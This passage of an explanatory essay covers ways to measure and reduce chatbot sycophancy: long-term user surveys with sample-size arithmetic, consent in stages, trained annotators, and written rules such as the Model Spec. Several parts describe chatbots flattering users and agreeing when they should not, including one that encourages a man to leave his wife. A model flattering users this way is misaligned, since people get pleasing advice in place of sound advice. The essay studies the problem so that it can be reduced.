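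Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment", and that even a few are very useful for checking an index. A developer could use early signs for most decisions and run a six-month survey for some, especially after changing how agreeable the chatbot is.

### How many users, and how many months?

A common rule of thumb gives the number of replies needed for each version:

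replies = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of satisfied users and d is the difference the developer wants to detect. The factor of 16 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect a two-point difference when about 70% of users are satisfied, the developer needs 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.02² = 8,400 replies for each version. If 10% of people reply, that requires 84,000 invitations, or nearly 150,000 if reply rates are as uneven as those in the table above.

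A two-point difference is a reasonable target because it amounts to about 0.04 standard deviations, and according to Cunningham and colleagues, even large changes to social media feeds usually shift broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05. A company with a billion users can easily send 150,000 invitations, but a start-up with 50,000 users might have to settle for detecting a five-point difference, which takes about 1,340 replies per version.

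Collecting more replies won't correct for a difference in who replies. Suppose 70% of each version's users are satisfied, and 10% of satisfied users reply. If 10% of dissatisfied users reply for the first version but only 9% do for the second, satisfied users will make up 70% of the first version's replies and 72.2% of the second's. A one-point difference in the reply rate would give the second version a false lead larger than the difference the developer was looking for.

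The delay is a bigger obstacle for large developers. A developer that released a new model every two weeks would release about a dozen more before six-month reviews of the first one came in. The new models might not all replace old ones, but reviews of a chatbot that nobody uses any more have limited value.

One solution is to compare training methods instead of individual chatbot versions. The developer could maintain two series of models, one trained with thumbs ratings and one without, and update both at every release. Each user would stay with the same series for six months. The reviews would then show which method had worked better over that period, and the developer could apply the result to its next model even if the earlier ones had been replaced. Sigerson and colleagues say many long-term experiments already work roughly like this, but warn that it becomes hard to tell which of the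 many updates caused a result. The developer would also have to pay to train, test and run two chatbots.

At least seven platforms have run experiments on a single feature for three months or more. In a Facebook test that lasted over a year, people who were sent fewer notifications spent less time on the site at first but more by the end, so a developer that had stopped the test early would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

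### Privacy and consent

The survey would ask about debts, illnesses and quarrels, and the answers may include details about relatives who never agreed to take part. How much data the developer has to collect depends on how it plans to use the reviews. To choose between two versions, it only needs to know which version each person used and how they answered. It can show people their old conversations without any employee reading them. Training a reward model is much more sensitive because the developer has to link each conversation to what later happened in the person's life.

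The developer should ask users for permission in stages, first to contact them later, then to use their answers, and finally to link those answers to their conversations. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did something similar with BITE, which kept browsing records on the user's computer unless she agreed to share a particular period. Some people will refuse at each stage, though, and those with the most painful stories may be the most likely to do so. The developer can't show users a conversation they have deleted, and shouldn't keep a hidden copy for the survey.

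Some invitations could also hurt the people who receive them. A man who left his wife after a chatbot encouraged him may not want an email asking how things turned out. A developer that already believes one version is dangerously flattering also shouldn't give it to people for six months to gather proof. This kind of experiment is easier to justify when the developer doesn't know which version is better and will stop early if serious harm appears.

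### Trained annotators and written rules

A developer could instead pay trained annotators to judge replies and get their verdicts within days. An annotator has no savings in the bakery and no reason to enjoy praise for it. She also judges particular replies, so the developer doesn't have to work out which reply her verdict applies to. But she has to guess how the advice will turn out, and Han and colleagues note that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities.

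Annotators often disagree, too. At Meta, Nie and colleagues had three people judge the same pairs of replies. When the researchers tested reward models against one randomly chosen annotator, training hardly improved accuracy, which stayed at about 59% to 60% for one type of model. When they used only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. Pooling even three opinions made the improvement visible. However, the annotators were judging how engaging a reply was, so their agreement doesn't show that the advice was good. To reduce sycophancy, a developer has to ask annotators to look for it.

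Developers can use written rules to guide how their models behave. OpenAI publishes its rules in a long document called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its equivalent a constitution. OpenAI has said that when a user asks whether to break up with her boyfriend, ChatGPT should help her think it through rather than give her an answer. It also worked with more than 90 doctors in over 30 countries to write scoring guides for complex conversations about health. Rules like these can address harms that users don't notice, and developers can apply them without waiting six months for reviews.

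YouTube already uses written standards to override user satisfaction. It acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat, but doesn't want to recommend such videos. Evaluators judge how reliable videos are using public guidelines and help from experts such as doctors. YouTube then trains a model to apply their judgments to the whole site. A chatbot's developer could do the same with reviews, so that a five-star review wouldn't count in favour of a false claim.

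Rules can also have unintended effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that telling an AI grader to value admirable qualities such as supportiveness made the model it trained more likely to agree when it shouldn't. Someone writing a rule may not foresee this, and annotators who follow the rule won't correct it. Later reviews could reveal such problems. For instance, OpenAI could apply its rule about breakups to a random half of the people who ask, and give the other half a candid opinion. Six months later, it could ask both groups what they did, what happened, and whether they wished the chatbot had answered differently.

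Nobody has published a direct comparison of annotators, written rules and later user reviews as ways to reduce sycophancy. The three would probably work best together. Rules and annotators would guide daily training, and a few large surveys of users would test whether the favoured replies serve people well. If users kept reporting trouble after advice that annotators had rated highly, the developer would know which instructions to re-examine.
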